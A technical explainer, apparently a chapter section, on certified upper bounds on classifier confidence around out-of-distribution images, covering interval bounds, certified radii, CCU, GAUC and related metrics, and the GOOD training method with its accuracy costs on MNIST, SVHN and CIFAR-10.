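How much a tighter verifier helps depends on how the network was trained. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, observe that networks trained directly on certified bounds usually gain little from a verifier more accurate than the one used in training. The results of Gowal and colleagues at 8/255 fit this pattern, since an exact solver improved the IBP figure by less than half a percentage point.

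De Palma and colleagues instead trained networks on adversarial examples and penalized the areas of the ReLU relaxation triangles, so that branch and bound could later verify the networks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, branch and bound proved 61.97% of test images robust on average, while 66.39% withstood an attack, which left fewer than five percentage points undecided. The networks' accuracy on unaltered images was 78.19%.

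Even the best tools can run out of time on networks with certified training. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 label problems per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The unfinished share was 14.33% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 and 1.32% for the same design at 8/255.

A tighter method could lower GOOD80's bound on the chimpanzee's ball from 22.7% to no less than 15%, the highest confidence found so far. It could help much more with the ACET network, which has no useful bound yet. But that network was never trained for IBP, so it may have too many unstable ReLUs for branch and bound to finish, and the triangle relaxation alone may be too loose to prove anything useful.

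## The certified radius and how it is summarised

The methods described so far start from a ball of fixed radius and produce a bound on the confidence. A designer who has already chosen the threshold τ can turn the calculation round and look for the largest ball on which the bound stays at or below τ. The radius of that ball is the input's certified radius. If $u(x,\varepsilon)$ is the certified confidence bound on $B(x,\varepsilon)$, then

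$$r_\tau(x)=\max\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : u(x,\varepsilon)\le\tau\}.$$

Because $u$ is an upper bound, the certified radius never exceeds the true radius. If an attack finds an input with confidence above τ, the true radius is smaller than the distance to that input.

### Finding the radius by bisection

No formula gives $r_\tau(x)$ directly, but computing $u(x,\varepsilon)$ for any one ε is easy. With interval bounds, the search is also simple. Enlarging the ball widens the interval of every pixel, and at each layer the new intervals contain the old ones, so the certified bound cannot fall as ε grows. Every radius below $r_\tau(x)$ therefore passes the test and every radius above it fails. Bisection finds the point where this changes:

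1. Compute the confidence at $x$ itself. If it exceeds τ, stop, because no ball around $x$ satisfies the guarantee.
2. Choose an upper limit $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and test it. If it passes, return it. Otherwise set $lo=0$ and $hi=\varepsilon_{\max}$.
3. Test the midpoint of $lo$ and $hi$. If it passes, move $lo$ to it. If it fails, move $hi$ to it.
4. Repeat step 3 until $hi-lo$ is small enough, and return $lo$.

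The program returns $lo$ rather than the last midpoint because only $lo$ has passed the test. For images, an upper limit of 1 is always enough, since a ball of radius 1 contains every valid image. Twenty halvings find the radius to within a millionth and take about as much compute as forty ordinary forward passes.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced Fast-Lin, uses the same search to find the largest ball on which the label provably stays the same. Liu and colleagues point out that the search works with any method that bounds a network's outputs.

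The two-neuron network shows how much the radius depends on the bound. At the origin both its logits are 0, so its confidence there is 50%. For τ = 75%, the difference $f_1-f_2$ may be at most $\log 3$, or about 1.0986. Each method's bound on this difference is proportional to ε:

| Method | Bound on $f_1-f_2$ | Certified radius at τ = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logit bounds | 6ε | 0.183 |
| Joint interval bound | 4ε | 0.275 |
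| Linear relaxation | 3ε | 0.366 |
| Exact maximum | 2ε | 0.549 |

With the joint interval bound and an upper limit of 1, bisection rejects 1 and 0.5, accepts 0.25, and rejects 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125. It then accepts 0.265625, so the radius lies between 0.266 and 0.281. The value 0.275 in the table is rounded up from 0.27465. At 0.275 the bound is 75.03%, so a certified radius has to be rounded down to 0.274.

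The radius also depends on the threshold τ. Raising τ from 75% to 90% doubles every radius in the table, because $\log 9 = 2\log 3$. Radii from two papers are comparable only if both use the same threshold.

### When a larger ball gets a lower bound

Linear relaxation can break the rule that the bound never falls as ε grows. This is because each lower slope is chosen to minimise the relaxation's area (1 if $u \ge -l$, otherwise 0). *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives this as CROWN's choice. As the ball grows, a neuron can switch from one slope to the other, which makes the final bound jump, sometimes downwards.

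A network with a single pixel $x$ is enough to show this. Let its two logits satisfy

$$f_1-f_2 = 3x-\max(0,\,3x-1)-0.5 ,$$

and take balls around a black pixel, $x=0$, so that the pixel runs from 0 to ε. The difference rises from −0.5 to 0.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1/3, and then stays at 0.5. The confidence therefore never exceeds 62.2%.

The ReLU's input runs from −1 to $3\varepsilon-1$. While ε is below 2/3, CROWN uses a slope of 0, which replaces the ReLU with zero and gives the bound $3\varepsilon-0.5$. At ε = 0.6 this allows a confidence of 78.6%. From ε = 2/3, the slope is 1, the two $3x$ terms cancel, and the bound is 0.5, which is exact. With τ = 75%, CROWN certifies every radius up to 0.532 and every radius from 0.667 to 1, but no radius in between. A program that starts from an upper limit of 0.6 to save time returns 0.532, although the certificate at radius 1 covers all the smaller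 balls.

The radius the program returns is still sound, because the program certified it, but it is smaller than it needs to be. Testing a few larger radii afterwards may improve it. The full linear program avoids the problem as long as the intervals $[l,u]$ widen with ε, because the triangle for a narrow interval lies inside the triangle for a wider one.

### Inputs that already exceed the threshold

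If the confidence at $x$ is above τ, the guarantee is false at the centre of the ball, so no verifier can certify it. Most summaries count such an input as a radius of 0. It is better to count these inputs separately as well, because a confidence above τ at the centre is an error of the classifier, while a tiny radius around a low-confidence input may only mean that the bounds are loose and a tighter method could certify a larger radius.

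### The ball bound of CCU

CCU's two density models allow a different calculation, which does not use the network's internals. Meinke and Hein derived it before anyone had used IBP to certify low confidence.

Replace the softmax probability in CCU's formula with 1, its highest possible value. The confidence then depends only on the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and increases with it, so an upper bound on the ratio gives an upper bound on the confidence. Now consider all $x$ within distance $R$ of a point $x_0$. By the triangle inequality, $x$ is at least $d(x_0,\mu_k)-R$ from each in-distribution centre $\mu_k$ and at most $d(x_0,\nu_l)+R$ from each out-distribution centre $\nu_l$. The ratio is therefore at most

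$$b(R)=\frac{\sum_k A_k\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big)}{\sum_l B_l\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2}{2\theta_l^2}\Big)} ,$$

and for every class $y$

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p(y\mid x)\;\le\;\frac1K\cdot\frac{1+K\,b(R)/\lambda}{1+b(R)/\lambda}.$$

This bound is Corollary 3.1 of the paper. Like IBP, it combines extremes that may occur at different points, treating $x$ as if it were at once as close as possible to every in-distribution centre and as far as possible from every out-distribution centre. Meinke and Hein note that the bound is tight only for very special arrangements of the centres.

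To get a radius, write the threshold as a multiple of the minimum confidence, $\tau=\nu/K$ with $1<\nu<K$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\nu/K$ and solving for $b$ gives

$$b(R)=\lambda\,\frac{\nu-1}{K-\nu}.$$

Since $b$ increases with $R$, bisection finds the single solution, provided $b(0)$ is not too large. For ten classes with $\nu=1.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the right-hand side is 0.1/8.9, so the in-distribution density must stay below about 1/89 of the out-distribution density. For a hundred classes, the limit is about 1/989.

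### Two hundred noise images

Meinke and Hein used this bound to test other detectors. For each of five datasets, they drew 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest ball around each on which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1 times the minimum (11% for ten classes and 1.1% for CIFAR-100). The required $R$ existed for every image. They then attacked each detector inside these balls, with 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points. An attack succeeded if it found a point where the detector's confidence was higher than its median confidence on real test images.

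| Attack success rate (%) | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Training with a GAN | 43.5 | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 89.5 |
| ACET | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| CCU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FashionMNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random neurons switched off. The GAN method trains a second network to generate images near the training data, and the classifier should have low confidence on these images. Four more detectors, including an ensemble of five networks, failed on every image of every dataset.

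Without an attack, noise is easy to detect. Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 98.8% on plain uniform noise, but the attack reduced it to 0%. Low confidence on a sample of noise images is therefore very weak evidence of low confidence on the inputs around them.

The comparison favours CCU, because its own proof determined the balls. The balls are also large, and some of the images the attacks found look quite different from the noise they started from. Meinke and Hein found that no ball contained a training or test image from its dataset.

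CCU's confidence is also below the 11% threshold on 5.29% of the real images in the CIFAR-10 test set. A system that refers inputs to a human at 11% confidence or less would therefore refer all the certified noise and about one in nineteen real photographs. The corresponding shares of test images are 1.30% for CIFAR-100, 0.08% for SVHN and zero for the other two datasets.

### Why the radii mean little in the l∞ norm

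CCU's radii use a Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to how much the training images vary in it:

$$d(x,y)=\big\|C^{-1/2}(x-y)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training images, except that Meinke and Hein raise any eigenvalue below a millionth of the largest one to that threshold. A ball in this distance is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where the images vary more. Its longest axis can be a thousand times as long as its shortest.

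An l∞ ball extends equally far along every pixel axis, so an ellipsoid that contains it has to be large enough even in its thinnest direction. For all $y$ in the l∞ ball of radius ε around $x$,

$$d(x,y)\;\le\;\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C^{-1})}\;\|x-y\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d\,\lambda_{\max}(C^{-1})}\;\varepsilon ,$$

where the $d$ under the root is the number of coordinates and $\lambda_{\max}(C^{-1})$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C^{-1}$, or one over the smallest eigenvalue of $C$. The appendix of Bitterwolf and colleagues has the largest eigenvalue of $C$ itself here, which is a mistake.

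Suppose the data have two coordinates, with standard deviations 1 and 0.001, so that the eigenvalues of $C$ are 1 and $10^{-6}$. For ε = 0.01, the correct formula gives a Mahalanobis radius of 14.1, while the printed one gives 0.014. But a step of 0.01 in the second coordinate has a Mahalanobis length of 10, so the ellipsoid of radius 0.014 does not contain the l∞ ball.

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, and the smallest eigenvalue of $C$ is tiny. The ellipsoid that contains even a small l∞ ball is then so large that CCU's bound is useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, even around uniform noise, the bounds exceeded the highest confidence on any real test image. Correcting the misprint weakens the bounds further, because the correct radius is larger than the printed one when pixel values are between 0 and 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is at its floor.

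The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, so a radius is meaningful only together with its norm. When Meinke and Hein trained a version of ACET on noise with l∞ balls of radius 0.3, attacks inside CCU's ellipsoids succeeded on 64.5% of the noise images for CIFAR-10, compared with none for the ACET network in the table. They attribute this to the small overlap between the two kinds of region.

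### Averages and shares

A test set produces thousands of radii, which have to be reduced to a few numbers in a paper. For example, if five OOD images have certified radii of 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12, the mean is 0.03, the median is 0.01, and 60% of the images are certified at ε = 0.01.

Only one of the five images has a radius at or above the mean. That image contributes 80% of the mean, and doubling its radius would raise the mean to 0.054 without changing the median or the share certified at 0.01. The median is stable but does not show that two images have no guarantee. The certified share is directly relevant to a system that must withstand changes of size 0.01, but a radius of 0.0099 counts as a failure, and radii of 0.01 and 0.12 count equally.

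A curve of the certified share against ε contains all this information, and the area under it is the mean certified radius. In the example, the curve is at 60% from 0 to 0.01, at 40% from 0.01 to 0.02 and at 20% from 0.02 to 0.12, so the area is 0.006 + 0.004 + 0.02 = 0.03.

A large certified radius is not always desirable. The ball of radius 0.5 around a grey image with every value at 0.5 contains every valid image, so a certified radius of 0.5 would prove that the network is never confident on any valid image. In a useful classifier, the radius has to be small enough that the ball contains no image the classifier should recognise.

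One can also fix ε and average the certified confidence bounds. Unlike the certified share, this mean doesn't depend on a threshold, but very different sets of bounds can have the same mean. For example, the mean is 55% both when every bound is 55% and when half are 10% and half are 100%, but at τ = 25% no images are certified in the first case and half are in the second. For GOOD80, Bitterwolf and colleagues report a mean bound of 64.4% over the CIFAR-100 test images at ε = 0.01. The chimpanzee's bound of 22.7% is much lower, and therefore much better, than this mean.

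### The case against the average certified radius

The mean radius has drawn heavy criticism in the related field of randomised smoothing, which certifies labels by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A \ge 0.5$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the label is constant within a Euclidean distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Papers often rank such classifiers by the average certified radius (ACR), which counts misclassified inputs as 0.

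Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using ACR. They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the number of noisy copies is large enough. They also show that easy inputs dominate the average. With σ = 1, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

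To test how much this matters, Sun and colleagues discarded hard images during training, gave more weight to easy ones and searched for the most difficult noise around them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ACR rose from 0.562 with plain noise training to 0.760, higher than any published method they compared. Accuracy without perturbation fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

The objection about constant classifiers applies even more strongly to low-confidence guarantees. On a balanced two-class problem, a constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, and those inputs add nothing to ACR. But for the useless network with equal logits, IBP certifies the largest possible radius on every OOD image. Medians, certified shares and mean bounds have the same weakness because they too use only OOD images.

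The dominance of easy inputs carries over only in part. A few very large radii can raise any mean, as in the example with five images, and an image above the threshold adds nothing, whether its confidence is just above τ or close to 100%. But the extreme reward for improving easy inputs does not carry over, because it comes from the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which becomes very steep near 1, and interval bounds don't involve this function. In the two-neuron network, for instance, halving the logits doubles the radius.

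Sun and colleagues also found that the ranking of classifiers depends on how many noisy copies the test uses. In a two-class example, a constant classifier beats one whose $p_A$ is 0.9 on every input when the test uses 50 copies, loses with 100 and wins again with 200. IBP avoids this problem because it draws no samples, but the choice of verifier can have a similar effect. A network trained for IBP may look better than another under interval bounds and worse under branch and bound with a long time limit.

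Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the certified accuracy at each radius, which is already normal practice for deterministic certificates. The equivalent for low-confidence guarantees is a curve showing the share of inputs certified at each radius, but it needs to be reported with a measure of performance on in-distribution inputs.

### GAUC and AAUC

The guaranteed AUC (GAUC) brings in-distribution inputs into the measure itself. Draw an in-distribution input $X$ and an OOD input $Z$ at random. Let $c(X)$ be the confidence at $X$. For the ball around $Z$, let $a(Z)$ be the highest confidence an attack found, $m(Z)$ the true maximum and $u(Z)$ the certified bound. Then

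$$\text{GAUC}=P\big(c(X)>u(Z)\big)\;\le\;P\big(c(X)>m(Z)\big)\;\le\;P\big(c(X)>a(Z)\big)=\text{AAUC}.$$

Meinke and colleagues call the middle quantity the worst-case AUC. In this measure, every OOD input moves to the worst point in its own ball. They reject using the single worst input of the whole out-distribution, because one confident mistake would bring that measure close to zero.

Suppose four in-distribution images have confidences of 95%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and three OOD images have certified bounds of 22.7%, 50% and 100%. The in-distribution confidence exceeds the OOD bound in 7 of the 12 pairs, so the GAUC is 58%. If attacks on the OOD images reach confidences of 15%, 20% and 70%, the AAUC is 10/12, or 83%, and the worst-case AUC lies between the two.

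AAUC and GAUC may be measured on different samples. Attacks require a lot of computation, so Bitterwolf and colleagues measured AAUC on 1,000 images from each test set but GAUC on the whole set. Small gaps between the two figures can therefore be partly due to chance.

The standard definition of AUC counts a tie as half a success, so a network whose confidence is always $1/K$ scores 50%. This rule can be misleading for guarantees. In single-precision arithmetic, a confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the other classes' total probability is below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. If 60% of the in-distribution confidences round to 1, and so does every certified bound, the standard rule gives a GAUC of 30% although nothing has been proved. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore define a conservative AUC in which ties count as zero, consistent with the strict inequalities above. The two rules gave the same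 values for all the networks in their paper.

GAUC compares the actual confidence on an in-distribution input with the highest confidence that the proof cannot exclude for an OOD input. A GAUC of 40% means that, in 40% of the pairs, provably no change within the ball can lift the OOD input's confidence above the in-distribution input's. Guessing achieves an ordinary AUC of 50%, but this is not the baseline for GAUC, since a network without useful bounds has a GAUC of 0%.

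A GAUC below 50% doesn't prove that a detector recognises OOD inputs. For example, if the score is an image's average brightness, and brightness has the same normal distribution in both collections, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then the ordinary AUC is 50% and the score can't distinguish the collections. But no change within a ball of radius 0.01 can raise the average by more than 0.01, so the GAUC is about 47%. A GAUC of 40% is impressive only if the ordinary AUC is high, meaning that the score separates the unaltered images.

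An AUC also depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested networks for handwritten digits on handwritten letters. The network trained with outlier exposure had an AUC of 92.7%, but its mean confidence on the letters was 87.9%, so a system that accepted inputs with confidence above 50% would have accepted most of them.

### False positives at a fixed threshold

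A deployed system needs a single threshold. A common choice is the value $t$ that 95% of in-distribution inputs reach, which fixes the true positive rate at 95%. An OOD input that reaches $t$ is a false positive. The certified false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs whose certified bound is at least $t$, because the proof cannot rule out that a change within the ball makes the system accept them. This rate is one minus the share certified strictly below $t$, so it resembles the certified share, except that the in-distribution data determine the threshold.

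The certified false positive rate can be very poor even when the GAUC is excellent. Meinke and Hein calculate that if CCU's confidence reached its 11% bound in all 200 noise balls for CIFAR-10, the AUC would still be 94.71%, because only 5.29% of the test images have confidence below 11%. But accepting 95% of the test images requires a threshold below 11%, so the certified false positive rate is 100% because the bounds do not exclude any of the 200 balls.

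Trained networks show the same pattern. On four OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, the main model of Meinke and colleagues has GAUCs between 38% and 58% but certified false positive rates of at least 99.9%. Without attacks, its false positive rate on house numbers is only 9.1%. They concluded that no method of the time could give useful certified bounds on the false positive rate. For a system that has to accept nearly all genuine inputs, the certified false positive rates are more discouraging than the GAUCs.

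Two extreme networks show what each measure can detect. One always has equal logits, and the other is an ordinary network whose certified bound at the chosen ε is always 100%:

| Measure | Equal logits | No useful bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median radius | largest possible | near 0 |
| Share certified at ε | 100% | 0% |
| Mean certified bound | 1/K | 100% |
| GAUC, ties count as zero | 0% | 0% |
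| Certified false positive rate | 100% | 100% |

The measures that use only OOD inputs give the useless equal-logit network a perfect score. GAUC and the certified false positive rate give both networks the worst score, although the ordinary network may do very well at classification and OOD detection on unaltered images. Accuracy and ordinary AUC must therefore be reported alongside the certified figures.

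Even then, the result of one training run can mislead, because most methods have a setting that trades performance on ordinary inputs for stronger certificates. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) studied this problem for label robustness by searching each method's settings automatically and comparing the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither accuracy nor certified accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. They found that recent advances were smaller than earlier papers had suggested, and that no method was best along the whole front. A comparison of low-confidence guarantees could plot GAUC against accuracy or ordinary AUC in the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues partly do this by reporting eight versions of GOOD for each dataset.

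## Training the classifier for low bounds, and what it costs

A classifier usually has a GAUC of zero unless its training included the certified bounds. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed the bounds for networks with ordinary training, outlier exposure and ACET on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The average bound on confidence was 100.0% on every OOD test set, including uniform noise, and every GAUC was 0.0%. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), lowers the bounds by including them in the training loss.

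### Why low confidence does not produce low bounds

The outlier-exposure network for CIFAR-10 has low confidence on uniform noise, 15.6% on average. The problem is that before a network is trained on the bounds, its intervals can be orders of magnitude wider than the logit differences of about 1.1 that a certified bound of 25% allows.

ACET also leaves the intervals wide, although it searches the ball around each image from the training out-distribution for points of high confidence. The search is a 40-step attack that starts at the image and changes pixels by 2ε/41 per step, so 21 steps are enough to reach the edge of the ball. The network then learns to have low confidence at the most confident point the attack found. Hein and colleagues originally used smoothed noise as the out-distribution, but Bitterwolf and colleagues got much better results with photographs.

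This training works well against attacks. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and ε = 0.01, the AAUC against CIFAR-100 was 11.0% for outlier exposure and 74.5% for ACET. Against SVHN, the figures were 3.7% and 88.0%. But ACET's loss depends on the network's output at individual points, and a network can have the right output at every point while its interval bounds are useless.

For example, take a two-class network with one pixel $x$ and two identical hidden neurons, $h_1=h_2=\max(0,x)$. The logits $f_1=c\,h_1$ and $f_2=c\,h_2$ are always equal, so the confidence is 50% everywhere. ACET's loss is at its minimum for every value of $c$, so training does not change $c$. IBP, however, treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. If $x$ runs from 0.4 to 0.6, its upper bound on $f_1-f_2$ is $0.2c$. For $c=100$ this bound is 20, and the certified bound on the confidence is almost exactly 100%. Training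 on a loss that includes the bound would reduce $c$.

According to Meinke and colleagues, Berrada and colleagues used a tighter verifier to obtain guarantees for ACET networks, but GOOD's guarantees were significantly better. ACET's robustness to attacks also varies from one training run to another. A released ACET model for CIFAR-10 had an AAUC of 80.5% against CIFAR-100 when Meinke and colleagues attacked it. When they trained ACET themselves with a different network and a different set of unrelated images, the AAUC was 4.0%.

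### The GOOD loss

Let $D(x,\varepsilon)$ be the largest of the interval bounds $D_{kj}$ on the logit differences over the ball. It is never negative, because the difference between a logit and itself is zero. GOOD penalises each unrelated image by

$$\mathcal L(x;\varepsilon)=\log\!\Big(\frac{D(x,\varepsilon)^2}{2}+1\Big)$$

and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathcal L(x;\varepsilon)\big],$$

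where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the second term.

The second term uses a logarithm because $D$ starts out so large that it would otherwise swamp the first term. With the logarithm, a bound of 1,000 gives a loss of 13.1 and a bound of 10 gives 3.9. Halving a large $D$ lowers the loss by about 1.4, whatever its size. Once $D$ is well below 1, the loss is close to $D^2/2$, which is smooth at zero and continues to reduce the remaining differences.

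The gradient of this loss passes through the whole interval recursion, so training can lower $D$ by shrinking weights, by changing their signs so that fewer contributions cancel, or by switching neurons off throughout the ball. The MNIST networks appear to rely heavily on switched-off neurons, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most OOD images lay in regions where the network's output was completely flat.

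The same effect appears far from the data. Meinke and colleagues started from CIFAR-100 images and moved outwards in 100 random directions. The confidence of the ordinary, outlier-exposure and ACET networks rose towards 100%, but GOOD's stayed low because all the neurons in its last hidden layer had switched off. Hein and colleagues' theorem has an exception for this case, which seemed negligible for ordinary weights. GOOD's training makes the exception common but doesn't guarantee it in every direction.

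The best methods for certified label robustness all use IBP in some form for training, even though linear relaxation gives tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues point to earlier work which found that tighter bounds make optimisation harder. Training on interval bounds also makes them tighter. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the gradients, a small step down the gradient of the extra loss due to the box does not reduce the tightness.

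### Raising the pressure slowly

A network with equal logits everywhere has a GOOD loss of zero, and training can easily converge to this solution. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, adding the full loss at once made the network give uniform predictions for all inputs, including those from its own classes, and it never recovered. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore increased both $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ gradually.

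On MNIST, training lasted 420 epochs, or passes through the in-distribution training set. The first two epochs used only the classification loss. Over the next hundred, $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 0.3. Larger values of $\kappa$ made training unstable without improving the results. ε began to grow at epoch 10 and reached 0.3 at epoch 130. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, training started from a network already trained with a method closely related to outlier exposure, then continued for 900 epochs. In these runs, ε reached its final value at epoch 204 and $\kappa$ reached 1 at epoch 298.

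A slow start doesn't help if the two terms conflict. The training out-distribution was 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the CIFAR pictures, but other photographs of dogs, cars and the other CIFAR-10 classes remained. Training a network to have low confidence on a ball around one photograph of a dog makes it hard for it to be confident on another.

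Their remedy is to drop the bound from the loss for the hardest images. In each batch of 128 unrelated images, the program computes $\mathcal L(x;\varepsilon)$ for every image and keeps this loss for those with the lowest values. For the others it uses $\mathcal L(x;0)$, which penalizes high confidence at the image but not around it. The number in a network's name is the percentage of images that keep the bound, so GOOD80 keeps it for 102 images in each batch, GOOD100 for all of them and GOOD0 for none.

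The network's current bounds determine the order of the images, so no one has to label the difficult ones. In a batch from late in a CIFAR-10 network's training, several of the images without a bound showed CIFAR-10 classes. For MNIST, whose digits have black backgrounds, the darker images tended to be the difficult ones.

### Digits and house numbers

The networks were plain stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers, seven layers deep for MNIST and eight for the other two datasets. On MNIST and SVHN, where the classes look quite unlike most photographs, GOOD100 gave the best overall results:

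| Classifier | OOD test set | AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 in grey | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Letters from printed fonts | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03 | Photographs of classrooms | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
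| SVHN, ε = 0.03 | Smooth noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

The SVHN network combines these guarantees with 96.3% accuracy. Its confidence averages 91.5% on house numbers, and its certified upper bound on confidence averages 16.7% around CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 is a fairly easy test because its pictures come from the same collection as the training out-distribution, but the GAUC is even higher for the classroom photographs, which come from elsewhere. When Bitterwolf and colleagues doubled the radius to 0.06 without retraining, the GAUC against CIFAR-100 was still 80.6%.

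GOOD100 is more accurate on SVHN than the networks with ordinary training (95.5%), outlier exposure (95.5%) and ACET (96.0%), but those networks were trained on a different schedule. GOOD0, which has the same type of loss without the balls, reached 97.0%, so the bounds may have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. On MNIST, GOOD0 reached 99.5% and GOOD100 reached 98.7%.

GOOD100's guarantees nearly fail on handwritten letters, although it is the best of all the methods tested when the letters are unaltered. Its average confidence on unaltered letters is 27.1%, compared with 75.0% for ACET. It gives its highest average confidence to "i" and "l", which can look like a 1, but surprisingly little to "o", which people often cannot tell from a 0. The average certified bound on its confidence around the letters is 99.2%. The worst-case AUC could be between 3.3% and 53.8%, and the upper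 end is hardly better than the 50.9% AAUC of outlier exposure.

The guarantee seems to fail on images in the style of MNIST, with thin bright strokes on a black background, where the network has to be confident on the digits. The GAUC is 1.8% on Omniglot, a collection of hand-drawn characters from many alphabets, but 99.3% on letters from printed fonts, so the subject of the images cannot be the reason. A radius of 0.3 also allows a large change to an MNIST-style image, since black pixels can rise to 0.3 and white ones can fall to 0.7. Some handwritten letters may then really be close to digits, so the bounds may not explain the whole gap.

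### The costs on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 shows the price of the guarantees more clearly, because its classes resemble the training out-distribution. In the next table, the OOD images are from CIFAR-100 and ε is 0.01:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 | AUC | AAUC | GAUC | Mean certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 95.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
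| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 85.1% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 71.8% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GOOD0 | 89.8% | 81.0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GOOD40 | 89.5% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% | 84.7% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 64.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 64.4% |
| GOOD95 | 90.4% | 53.1% | 80.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% | 52.0% |

**Accuracy** barely moves. It depends only on which logit is largest, and the loss can shrink the differences between logits without changing their order.

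That comparison holds the architecture fixed, but GOOD's choice of architecture also lowers accuracy. With ordinary training, a ResNet18, a standard network with 18 layers, reaches 95.0% accuracy in the experiments of Meinke and colleagues. GOOD cannot use the same network because interval bounds become too loose in deep networks. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on IBP bounds for label robustness, the share of training images they could certify peaked at seven layers. Extra width kept helping, but less and less. GOOD's network has few layers, but it is large and uses more memory than a ResNet50. Meinke and colleagues later avoided the restriction on depth by applying the bound to a separate small detector.

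GOOD80's 90.1% accuracy also did not carry over to other data. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have withdrawn it because of offensive labels, so Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 with another photograph collection, OpenImages. Its accuracy fell to 87.4%, 7.6 points below the ResNet18. They used the original code, whose settings may have suited the old collection better. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, no network trained with the same code and settings reached 25% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet18 reached 77.4%.

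**Detection of unaltered images** gets worse as the guarantees get stronger. Outlier exposure raises the AUC against CIFAR-100 from ordinary training's 84.3% to 92.4%, but GOOD80 loses most of that gain. GOOD80 keeps more of the gain against SVHN, where its AUC is 94.0%, compared with 97.6% for outlier exposure and 87.7% for ordinary training. GOOD100 has the highest GAUC against CIFAR-100, 54.2%, but its ordinary AUC is only 70.0%, well below that of ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 the best compromise. A user who expects few deliberate attacks might reasonably prefer GOOD40 or no guarantee.

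**Confidence on the network's own classes** falls the most. GOOD80 classifies 90.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its average confidence on them is 64.1%, so the dog in the chimpanzee example, at 100%, was far from typical. The average certified upper bound around CIFAR-100 images is also about 64%, which means the network's confidence near an average unfamiliar image could be about as high as its actual confidence on an average CIFAR-10 image.

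The lower confidence on familiar images does not show up in the AUC, but it does affect a system with a fixed threshold. Doubling all the logits would raise that confidence, but it would also raise the certified bounds. If the chimpanzee's logit differences all had the same bound, its certified confidence bound would rise from 22.7% to 43.7%.

The looseness of IBP doesn't explain the whole loss of confidence. ACET's average confidence is only 71.8%, even though it uses no interval bounds. Requiring low confidence throughout a ball seems to cause some of the loss however training enforces it, at least when the unrelated images include members of the network's own classes.

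### What the certificates add

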